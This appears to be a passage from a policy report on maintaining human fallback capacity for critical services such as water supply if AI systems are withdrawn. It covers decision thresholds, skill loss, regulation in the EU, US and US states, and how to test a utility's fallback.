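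*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes a similar argument about skills. It says people can hand over some tasks with little consequence, but need to keep their skills in others if they are expected to supervise the AI, challenge it or recover from its failure. It calls this "governable dependence", meaning dependence that people can observe, that suits their role and that leaves them the skills they still need, though it doesn't specify which skills those are.

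A 2026 commentary from RAND, an American research organisation, warns that every profession may be tempted to call itself indispensable. It suggests using CISA's list of 55 functions to decide which professions are. This would help less than RAND hopes, because the list is so broad that it will rule out few professions.

### When is a warning worth acting on?

A simple rule, invented for illustration, shows how much the size of a fallback affects the decision to withdraw AI:

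withdraw if p × H > (1 − c) × V × T + R

In this rule, p is the chance of a disaster if the AI keeps running, and H is what the disaster would cost. The share of normal output that the fallback delivers is c, the value of a normal day's output is V, the number of days without the AI is T, and the cost of restarting it is R. The left side is the expected harm that withdrawing the AI would prevent, and the right side is the cost of withdrawing it. The rule assumes that withdrawal would prevent the disaster completely.

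Suppose a normal day's output is worth 100 units, the withdrawal lasts 30 days and restarting causes no further loss. With a fallback that delivers 30% of normal output, the withdrawal loses 2,100 units. If the chance of disaster is 1%, withdrawal is worthwhile only if the disaster would cause a loss of more than 210,000 units, or nearly six years of normal output. With a fallback at 90%, the withdrawal loses 300 units, and the threshold falls to 30,000 units, or about ten months of output.

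| Chance of disaster | Smallest disaster worth acting on, fallback at 30% | Fallback at 60% | Fallback at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 10% | 21,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 210,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,100,000 | 1,200,000 | 300,000 |

If officials withdraw AI whenever there is a 1% chance of disaster, they will withdraw it about 100 times for each disaster they prevent. This is worthwhile only if the disaster would do more harm than 100 withdrawals. A fallback that only sustains survival may therefore be good enough in a clear emergency, but it is likely to fail when the evidence is weak and officials want to stop the AI as a precaution.

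Two precautionary stops in 2026 caused little disruption because few people depended on the models. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release without disclosing a specific national security finding. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. It paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, as Perez recounts. Neither case shows what officials would do about a model that had been running payment or power systems for five years.

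The rule also shows two cheaper ways to keep the losses from withdrawing the AI tolerable. One is to investigate faster. If investigators can clear the AI in just over four days, a fallback running at 30% of normal capacity loses no more output than one running at 90% for 30 days.

The other option is to withdraw the AI from fewer functions. Suppose two functions of equal value use the same model, one with a fallback at 90% and the other with a fallback at 30%. Withdrawing the model from both for 30 days loses 2,400 units, seven eighths of them from the function with the poor fallback. If officials can withdraw the model from one function at a time, they can act on weak evidence where the fallback is good. If they can't, one neglected fallback may discourage them from protecting either function.

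A high restart cost weakens the case for a near-full fallback. If restarting costs 1,000 units regardless of the fallback's capacity, the smallest disaster worth acting on at a 1% chance is 310,000 units with a 30% fallback and 130,000 with a 90% one. The second threshold is just over two fifths of the first, whereas without the restart cost it would be a seventh. Money might then be better spent on making restarts less expensive than on adding capacity. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them, which should reduce the restart cost.

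He also proposes delays before an AI agent's most dangerous actions become final, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. These delays would reduce the harm from a disaster and give officials time to gather better evidence before they withdraw the AI.

### Leverage

A customer would sensibly give up no more to keep an AI system than it would lose by doing without it. In the example, a customer with a 30% fallback would give up as much as 2,100 units to avoid 30 days without AI, and a customer with a 90% fallback would give up as much as 300. A supplier that threatened to withdraw its model could therefore demand seven times as much from the customer with the 30% fallback. It might ask for a higher price, or for the customer to oppose a new safety law.

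Competition between suppliers can reduce this leverage without any manual work. If a customer can switch to another company's model within a day, the first supplier has little to threaten the customer with, although the customer would still depend on AI.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift in leverage across whole countries in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work, spending and taxes. If AI did most of the work and governments handed out the wealth it produced, citizens would depend on governments that needed them much less.

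Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose this influence while staying comfortable. They call this "relative disempowerment", unlike "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs. This is a serious objection to setting every fallback at survival level, because a country could have enough food, water and power in reserve to keep everyone alive and still be unable to refuse anything to the company or government that controlled its AI.

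A fallback that only sustains survival still removes the worst threat, which is that people will die if they lose access to AI. People facing that threat have to accept any demand. If they can eat and drink without AI, they can refuse, though they will suffer serious hardship.

### Is extra capacity worth the money?

For a function that normally produces 100 units a day, raising the fallback from 30% to 90% of normal output saves 1,800 units in a 30-day AI withdrawal. If such a withdrawal happens once every ten years, the saving averages 180 units a year, or about 0.5% of normal output. If the staff the AI replaced cost 10% of output, keeping all of them would cost about 20 times as much as it saved.

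The better fallback also lets officials act on warnings they would otherwise ignore. Suppose a possible disaster would cost 100,000 units and has a 1% chance of happening, so preventing it is worth 1,000 units on average. Withdrawing the AI would cost 2,100 units with a 30% fallback, so officials would do nothing. With a 90% fallback it would cost 300, so they would withdraw the AI, for an average net gain of 700 units.

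Under the rule, however, the better fallback is never worth more than 1,800 units per warning, because if the disaster is bad enough, officials should withdraw the AI even with a poor fallback. This is a strong objection to requiring near-full replacement everywhere, but it assumes that officials follow the rule. A minister might refuse to accept a certain and visible loss to prevent a disaster that would probably never have happened. Then the better fallback could be worth much more, because without it nobody would withdraw the AI.

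RAND accepts that duplicate capacity is inefficient, but compares a reserve of trained workers to backup generators, which look unproductive until someone needs them. It proposes funded training places, retention pay for experienced staff, written procedures, and a pool of people who join drills and renew their certificates. It thinks governments will have to coordinate this because markets are better at cutting costs than at keeping enough capacity for emergencies.

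Companies would also be tempted to evade a legal requirement for near-full replacement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight may lose out to competitors that hand more control to AI. They expect people to try harder to get around a limit on AI the more value it sacrifices, so they regard most such limits as stopgaps. Their argument is about limits on AI's influence, but a company would have a similar reason to exaggerate what its fallback can do. A modest requirement that companies meet in practice could do more good than a 90% target that they meet only on paper.

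Near-full replacement is much cheaper when the fallback is software rather than staff. A bank that maintains its old rules engine can handle nearly all its payments without AI, and a company that loses one provider's model may get almost the same service from another. The cost objection is strongest against replacing all machine learning with staff.

### When losses get worse

Harm rises steeply once supply falls below essential demand, but the rule treats every lost unit as equally harmful. It would count a household's last 10 litres of water the same as 10 litres used on a lawn.

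Suppose essential demand is half of normal output. Losing a unit of output above that level causes one unit of harm, and losing a unit below it causes 20. The 20 is invented, and the true number might be far higher for power to a hospital. The table shows the harm from a 30-day withdrawal of AI.

| Fallback | Cost if every unit counts equally | Cost if units below essential demand count 20 times | Smallest disaster worth acting on at a 1% chance, using the higher cost |
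|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,100 | 13,500 | 1,350,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 300 | 30,000 |

Going from 30% to 50% now saves 12,000 units, ten times as much as going from 50% to 90%. That favours Perez's approach, because the first money should go towards raising every critical function to essential demand. But the minimum has to cover essential demand in full. A fallback at 40% would still leave essential uses short by a tenth of normal output.

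Even if harm is steeper, there is still an argument for a fallback that does more than meet essential demand. If the fallback meets all essential demand but no more, the disaster has to be five times as large to justify withdrawing the AI as it does with a 90% fallback, so officials with weak evidence would still often leave the AI running.

The rule can also fail if the disaster is human extinction, because some people would consider the harm so great that even a tiny chance of it justifies withdrawing AI, however poor the fallback. The dispute would then be over whether that chance is real. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence of severe disruption isn't evidence of extinction or permanent collapse, because anyone predicting those outcomes must also explain why people couldn't adapt or recover. An official who treated every warning as a warning of extinction would constantly withdraw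 AI.

### Essential demand can grow with AI

A fallback can become inadequate if demand grows and its capacity doesn't. In the invented town, a crew can pump 120,000 of the normal 200,000 gallons a day. Suppose essential demand is 100,000 gallons, which the crew can meet. If AI helps the utility serve twice as many people, normal output rises to 400,000 gallons and essential demand to 200,000. The same crew can then deliver only 30% of normal output and 60% of essential demand.

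Some of the growth won't be essential. If the extra water goes to golf courses, the crew still meets essential demand. Some growth may even disappear when the AI does, since a grid operator could switch off the data centres that run AI and send their electricity elsewhere. But people will come to rely on some of it. A hospital that treats more patients with AI's help will still have to care for them when the AI stops.

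A minimum set in gallons is easy to test but goes out of date, while one set as a share of output rises automatically as output grows and may become higher than necessary. A planner could avoid both problems by recalculating essential demand whenever output changes substantially.

The fallback may shrink at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in a skill once they think AI will take it over. A town could then have fewer trained operators and more residents well before AI runs its pumps.

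### If the AI never comes back

A fallback for a temporary withdrawal of AI only has to last until AI returns, but if the withdrawal is permanent, the fallback also has to grow, or the economy will stay at the reduced level indefinitely.

How fast a fallback grows can matter more than where it starts. Suppose one fallback begins at 50% of normal output and rises steadily to 100% over two years, while another begins at 80% but takes ten years to reach 100%. The table uses the original rule, in which every lost unit counts equally and a normal day is worth 100 units.

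| Fallback | Output lost in the first 30 days, before it starts to grow | Output lost by full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50%, recovers in 2 years | 1,500 | 18,250 |
| Starts at 80%, recovers in 10 years | 600 | 36,500 |

The 80% fallback is much better if the AI is withdrawn for a month but loses twice as much output if it never returns. A planner worried about permanent withdrawal should therefore pay for things that help a workforce grow, such as experienced instructors, training places, written procedures and spare manual controls.

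Maintaining or rebuilding a capability is hard once the experts have gone. RAND reports that American states had to bring back retired programmers in 2020 to keep unemployment benefits running, because few younger ones knew COBOL, the old language the systems used. Retired experts can help once, but they can't sustain a service for decades. In another case, nuclear scientists trying to restart production of some weapons materials could not reproduce an essential component from the 1970s and 1980s, and needed a substantial investment to rebuild the capability.

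Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to study how people lose and regain skills. It gives skill a value from 0 to 1. When AI is off and people do all the work themselves, skill grows at this rate:

growth = α × (skill + 0.01) × (1 − skill)

In Park and colleagues' model, skill helps people acquire more skill, so they learn about 25 times as fast at a skill level of 0.5 as at zero. The researchers conclude that recovery from near zero would take far longer than institutions plan for, and call the loss of skill practically irreversible.

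Their equation implies a less drastic outcome, provided the AI stays off. Skill grows faster as soon as people regain a little of it, so going from zero to 0.5 takes about five and a half times as long as going from 0.3 to 0.5. If people at 0.3 needed two years, people starting from zero would need about 11. That delay would be disastrous for a water supply, but people could still regain the skill.

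The evidence behind the model is thin. Park and colleagues set the speed of forgetting in each of four fields using a single result per field. One was a 21% relative fall in the rate at which 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths without AI, after 12 weeks of working with it. A curve with one adjustable number can always be made to fit one point, so fitting these results doesn't test the model. They also fitted the model to 15 countries' school mathematics scores, using internet access as a proxy for delegation, although many other things affect those scores. None of this evidence measures how quickly a utility could train a new crew.

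Park and colleagues make a more useful practical suggestion, which is to require people to do some tasks without AI. In their simulation, doing 20% of tasks this way leaves people with 92% more skill than the baseline. There is little reason to trust the exact number, but regular practice would help with both kinds of withdrawal, because the people who had practised could run the fallback at first and train others later.

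### Can people take the work back?

Writers on the gradual loss of human control mostly accept that people will delegate work to AI, but disagree about whether people could take that work back. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone isn't a loss of control, because people may still have real power to decide, a substitute for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. In their view, the loss would be permanent only if people no longer had a realistic way to restore their influence.

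They also say that recovery from a catastrophe needn't reproduce today's institutions or technology, so by their standard a fallback doesn't have to match AI. But they don't count survival alone as recovery, since people could stay alive and still have no influence over their future. A fallback should therefore do more than supply each person with 2,100 kilocalories a day. It should also leave people able to rebuild and to choose what they rebuild.

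*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) lists the ability to fall back among the conditions for delegating to AI responsibly, along with the ability to object to its decisions and obtain a remedy. It recommends that hospitals, courts and public agencies treat human skill as part of the system they maintain. A water company would then budget for training manual operators under maintenance, as it does for pumps, which would make the training harder for a manager to cut as an unnecessary cost.

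Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They fear that people could lose the usual ways of correcting course, because the companies, governments and cultures that might resist would all be under pressure to use more AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild human skill by normal means. Rebuilding might still be possible in that account, but it would take so much money for so long that institutions would rationally spend it on AI instead. The threshold would depend on how fast AI improves, how much institutions delegate and where the lost skills were, and nobody has measured it for any real service.

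*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or governments withdrew AI from time to time, people might have a reason and the time to keep their skills. This objection makes permanent dependence less certain, but it does not remove the need for a fallback, because an interruption could do great harm if it came after people had lost those skills.

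### False assurance

A fallback can make people less safe if they overestimate it. Suppose officials believe a fallback delivers 90% of normal output when it really delivers 40%. They receive a warning of a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost 50,000 units, so preventing it is worth 500. They withdraw the AI, expecting this to cost 300, but it costs 1,800. They would have done better to leave the AI running, and after that mistake they may ignore the next warning.

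False confidence in a fallback can also do harm before any AI is withdrawn. A company may hand more work to AI and let more staff go because its records list a fallback, and Shelby's example of the shrinking call centre shows how those cuts can then destroy the fallback. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* describes a similar danger in formal procedures for objecting to AI decisions. An institution that appears to take objections seriously may gain enough public trust to delegate even more to AI, which the paper calls "legitimacy laundering". A fallback that nobody tests could reassure the public in the same way.

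This danger is greatest for near-full replacement, because a company needs only a few tankers to show it can supply 10 litres of water, but must run most of its network without AI to show it can maintain 90% of normal service. Until it has done that, officials deciding whether to act on a warning should set c to the output from its last real test, even if the company promises much more in its plan.

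## Who sets the required level, and how is it proved?

A company that decides for itself how good its fallback should be will usually set the level too low, even if its managers are careful and honest. It pays the whole cost of the fallback but suffers only part of the harm when the service stops.

Suppose a water company supplies 100,000 people. Keeping enough staff who can run the plant without AI costs it £400,000 a year. About once every 20 years it loses its AI, and without those staff the taps would run dry for several days, causing £40 million of harm. The company would bear £1 million of that in lost bills and compensation.

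| | Average per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of the fallback | £400,000 |
| Losses to the company that the fallback prevents | £50,000 |
| Losses to everyone that the fallback prevents | £2 million |

The fallback is worth five times its cost if the benefit to the public is counted, but it costs the company eight times what it saves the company. Compensation would have to rise by £7 million per failure, or £70 for each person supplied, before the company gained from preparing. Even that might not work, because managers who cut the £400,000 will probably have moved on before the failure comes, and a company that faces a large enough bill can go bankrupt instead of paying it.

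Customers can't correct this by choosing a better-prepared supplier. Most households have only one water company, and nobody outside it can tell whether its staff could manage without AI.

Training has a similar problem, because a company that trains an operator may lose her to a competitor. RAND adds that few people will spend years learning a job they expect AI to take. Employers and governments that expect automation soon may also let training courses collapse. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. RAND, writing ten years later, calls that advice premature.

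### Law, public money or contracts

A government can require companies to keep a fallback, pay for it, or refuse to buy from companies that don't have one.

| | Legal duty | Public funding | Procurement terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, and then its customers | Taxpayers | The public body that buys the service |
| Who has to prepare | Every company the law covers | Companies and workers that accept the money | Companies that sell to public bodies |
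| Main weakness | Companies may comply only on paper | The money may pay for staff whom companies would have kept anyway | Many essential companies sell mainly to the public |

A legal duty suits the water company best, because its customers have no other supplier and the £400,000 would add only £4 a year to each person's bill. Procurement terms suit a business such as the oxygen supplier, because its hospitals could require a week of deliveries planned without AI before renewing the contract. Public money makes most sense for skills that many employers share.

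RAND's November 2026 proposal is mainly of this last kind. It calls for a reserve of critical workers, with funded training, written procedures and regular drills. RAND compares the reserve to the National Guard, whose part-time members keep up their skills through regular exercises. It suggests that states and cities start with pilots, without waiting for the federal government. A pilot would collect the documents for a critical function, map how people carry out its main tasks, and identify the skills they need.

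RAND doesn't say how large the reserve should be or what it would cost. Suppose the invented company needs 25 people to run its plant without AI but employs only ten who can. If 50 similar companies lost the same AI model, they would need 15 reservists each, or 750 in total. A reserve of 15 would be enough for only one of them. Reservists would also need to practise at the plants where they might serve, because much of what operators know is particular to one plant and never written down.

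### The European law

The EU AI Act deals with fallbacks only indirectly. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to "a halt in a safe state". For an AI system that runs a town's water pumps, the safe state might be with the pumps off, so the system could comply with Article 14 and still leave the town without water.

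Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust. Companies can achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup plans, but the article doesn't require them to have any. The backup could be a second AI model.

Perez notes that another article of the Act requires an organisation to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system presents a risk. The Act can therefore require a water company to stop using its AI while not requiring the company to be able to operate without it.

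These duties don't yet apply to AI in infrastructure. EU negotiators reached a political agreement to amend the Act in spring 2026, shortly before most of its provisions were due to take effect, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The earlier date covers systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in water or electricity supply, and the later one covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

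### The American bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring certain measures, including moving operations that depend on an AI system to a backup or an earlier version.

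The Secretary could consider this and decide against it. An earlier version is still AI, so it would help if the government withdrew one model but not if it withdrew all machine learning. The duties would fall only on companies that offer AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a water company with no fallback would owe nothing under the bill. A developer that defied a shutdown order could pay $20 million a day. It would have to tell users about the order where practicable, but the bill doesn't guarantee users time to prepare.

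The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, or he will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress but not the White House, which makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

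A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the ban would probably still let states require water companies to have fallbacks, because those companies don't develop AI.

California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely and to consider that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer can do little to prevent such disruption, because it can't train its customers' staff and may not know which customers use its model to run a plant. Having to consider disruption might even have delayed a necessary shutdown, since the disruption would have been greatest where customers were least prepared.

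### What Montana removed

In 2025 Montana came close to requiring what this kind of planning needs. The first draft of its *Right to Compute Act* covered critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part, but legislators then removed the strictest duties, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* also reports. The table compares the draft with the enacted text (Montana Legislature, 2025).

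| | First draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to human control | Within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Operating without AI | A fallback that lets operations continue | No requirement |
| Testing | Operators must test their plans | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Reviewed every year | Written after the AI is already in use |

The enacted law sets no deadline for writing the policy and no penalty for failing to write one. A plan an operator has prepared under federal rules also counts as the policy. The law applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. It doesn't define "consequential decision", so it is unclear whether scheduling pumps would qualify. It also excludes anti-fraud technology, which may be the AI that a bank's payments depend on most.

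An Ohio House committee has approved a similar bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which requires a risk policy but no fallback. The Ohio and Montana texts both refer operators to an international standard numbered 4200. The intended standard is apparently ISO/IEC 42001, so Ohio seems to have copied Montana's mistake.

### Is Perez right that no law requires a fallback?

Perez concludes that neither continuity law nor AI law requires organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI. His evidence on AI law is strong. He examined 40 laws, standards and company policies, mostly from the United States, Europe and Asia. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop AI or be able to stop it, but none requires the people who relied on it to be able to carry on without it. For example, a South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent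 imminent harm to people. Montana's law and Ohio's bill, which weren't in his sample, also fit his conclusion.

He provides less evidence about continuity law, citing only American examples: a security rule for health data, two cybersecurity standards for the electricity grid and a handbook for bank examiners. His sample of AI laws also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, and those laws are the most likely to contain a duty on banks or water companies.

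Some rules outside his sample apply whatever caused the failure. British water companies must provide emergency water when the piped supply fails, and British banks must stay within their impact tolerances in any severe but plausible disruption. To comply during a loss of AI, they must be able to deliver the required level of service without it.

Perez is therefore right about the rules he examined, but some regulators may already have the power to demand a fallback. They have not set a required level of capacity for when AI is lost, and they have no test with the AI switched off.

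### Preparing without knowing the odds

A regulator also has to decide which losses of AI a company must prepare for, although nobody can put reliable odds on most of them. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a method that doesn't need odds. Planners write a varied set of crises and ask three questions about each thing a government might need to do:

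- Would it help in this crisis?
- Could officials improvise it in time?
- Could anything else take its place?

They then rate how well it would work and what harm it might do to others. A government that can't agree on which crisis is most likely can still invest in measures that help in most of them.

The result depends on which crises the planners include. The US government once used 15 scenarios for national planning, and 12 of them concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities it drew up. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues vary three features of each type of crisis, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations.

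They have tried the method on only 13 of 65 capabilities, and they made the ratings themselves, no more than two for each. They judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance, but they consider the numbers tentative.

Their capabilities are government tasks, such as containing a dangerous model, but a water regulator could use the same method. A practised crew helps with the loss of one provider's model, a flaw in all machine learning, a cyberattack or a cut network connection, so it is worth having even if nobody can predict which will happen. However, the regulator couldn't use the method to decide how much water the crew should supply.

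Mengesha and colleagues also recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each type of crisis. They found that Britain assesses its emergency capabilities nationally but has named nobody to work out what all its departments would need in an AI crisis.

### Turning 30% into a test

Even Montana's first draft would have been hard to enforce, because an operator could "continue operations" while supplying very little water. Suppose a regulator instead requires the invented water company to maintain 30% of normal service for 30 days without AI. That level may be too low for a real city, but the example shows how a required percentage can be tested.

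The company normally pumps 20 million litres a day, of which 4 million leak from the pipes and 16 million reach customers. If it pumped only 30% of normal, or 6 million litres, leaks could still take 4 million, because pipes under pressure keep leaking when people use less. Customers would get 2 million litres, an eighth of normal. To deliver 30% of what customers usually get, or 4.8 million litres, the company has to pump 8.8 million, which is 44% of its normal output. The 4.8 million litres delivered come to 48 litres per person a day, including what hospitals and businesses use.

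**Shifts and staff.** Suppose one operator without AI can run equipment that pumps 3 million litres a day. The company then needs three operators on duty at all times, plus someone to treat and test the water and someone in charge. Filling those five posts day and night takes 840 hours of work a week. If people work 42 hours a week and a fifth of them are ill, on leave or unreachable, the company needs 25:

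trained staff = posts × 168 ÷ (weekly hours × share available) = 5 × 168 ÷ (42 × 0.8) = 25

These people can do other jobs at the company the rest of the time. The £400,000 a year then comes to £16,000 each for training, practice and extra pay.

**Stocks.** If the pumps stop when the AI does, the tanks have to supply customers until the crew takes over. Suppose the tanks always hold at least 5 million litres, enough for six hours at the normal rate. If it takes up to two hours to notice the problem and decide what to do, the crew has four hours to take control. The company also needs enough chlorine for 30 days. At 2 grams per 1,000 litres, that is 528 kilograms, or 660 with a quarter more to allow for less precise dosing by hand. The company shouldn't count on deliveries if its supplier might lose the same AI.

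In the exercise, the company disconnects its AI for 72 hours. Customers still expect their normal supply, so fixed-rule controllers and borrowed staff pump the other 11.2 million litres a day. That water doesn't count towards the result. With five posts to staff over six 12-hour shifts, there are 30 shifts to fill, so all 25 people can work at least once.

| Measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the crew to take control | 4 hours or less | More than 4 hours |
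| Water the crew pumps after taking control | At least 8.8 million litres in every 24 hours | Less in any 24 hours |
| Pressure from the crew's pumps | At or above the agreed minimum | Below it for more than 15 minutes |
| Water quality | Every sample is within legal limits | Any sample is outside them |
| Staff | All 25 work a shift, and nobody works longer than 12 hours at a time | Anyone is missing without a valid reason, or an outsider fills a post |
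| Chlorine left at the end | Enough for 27 more days at the rate used | Less than that |
| AI | Stays off | Anyone consults it or turns it back on |

The company has to meet every target. A regulator would choose its own figures, but should do so before the exercise, when nobody knows which targets the company will miss.

A failed exercise still gives officials a figure to plan with. If the crew pumped only 7 million litres a day, 3 million would reach customers after leaks, or about 19% of normal.

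Someone outside the company should run the test. Perez criticises AI laws that let a company judge for itself whether it has reached the point where it must act, and a company that tests its own fallback has the same conflict of interest. Shelby's fictional fallbacks, which exist only in a firm's records, could easily pass an inspection by the people who wrote those records.

The examiner must also be able to end the exercise and restore the AI if the water becomes unsafe. Stopping early for this reason would count as a fail, but the regulator shouldn't fine the company for it, because managers who feared a fine might continue the exercise for too long. The regulator should instead fine companies that refuse a test or falsify the results, and give those that fail a few months to improve and try again.

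### What three days can't show about a month

Ten people could staff the whole exercise by working three 12-hour shifts each, but keeping up that pattern for a month would mean working 84 hours a week. Requiring all 25 people to take part prevents a company from passing with too few, but it doesn't show how tired they would be by the fourth week or how many would have quit.

A short exercise can also miss problems that are common over a longer period. Suppose that without AI, a serious fault occurs at random about once every 20 days. The crew could pass a three-day exercise without dealing with the fault, because there is an 86% chance that it won't occur in that time. Over a month, there is a 78% chance that it will occur at least once.

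Some work, such as inspecting pumps and planning repairs, can wait three days but not 30. The examiner can use the exercise to measure how fast the crew uses chlorine and estimate how much it would need for a month, but can't tell from it whether the supplier would deliver more. The borrowed staff may also be unavailable in a real withdrawal if their own employers have lost the same AI.

The exercise also doesn't show whether customers would use 70% less water than normal, as they would have to. If they didn't, pressure would fall at the far ends of the network even though the crew had pumped everything the regulator required.

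The examiner can check some of this on paper, by asking for a month's rota with real names and for proof that suppliers could deliver without AI. The company could also run a two-week exercise every few years, in different seasons. Until it does, the regulator should record the company's result as 30% for three days, not 30% for a month.
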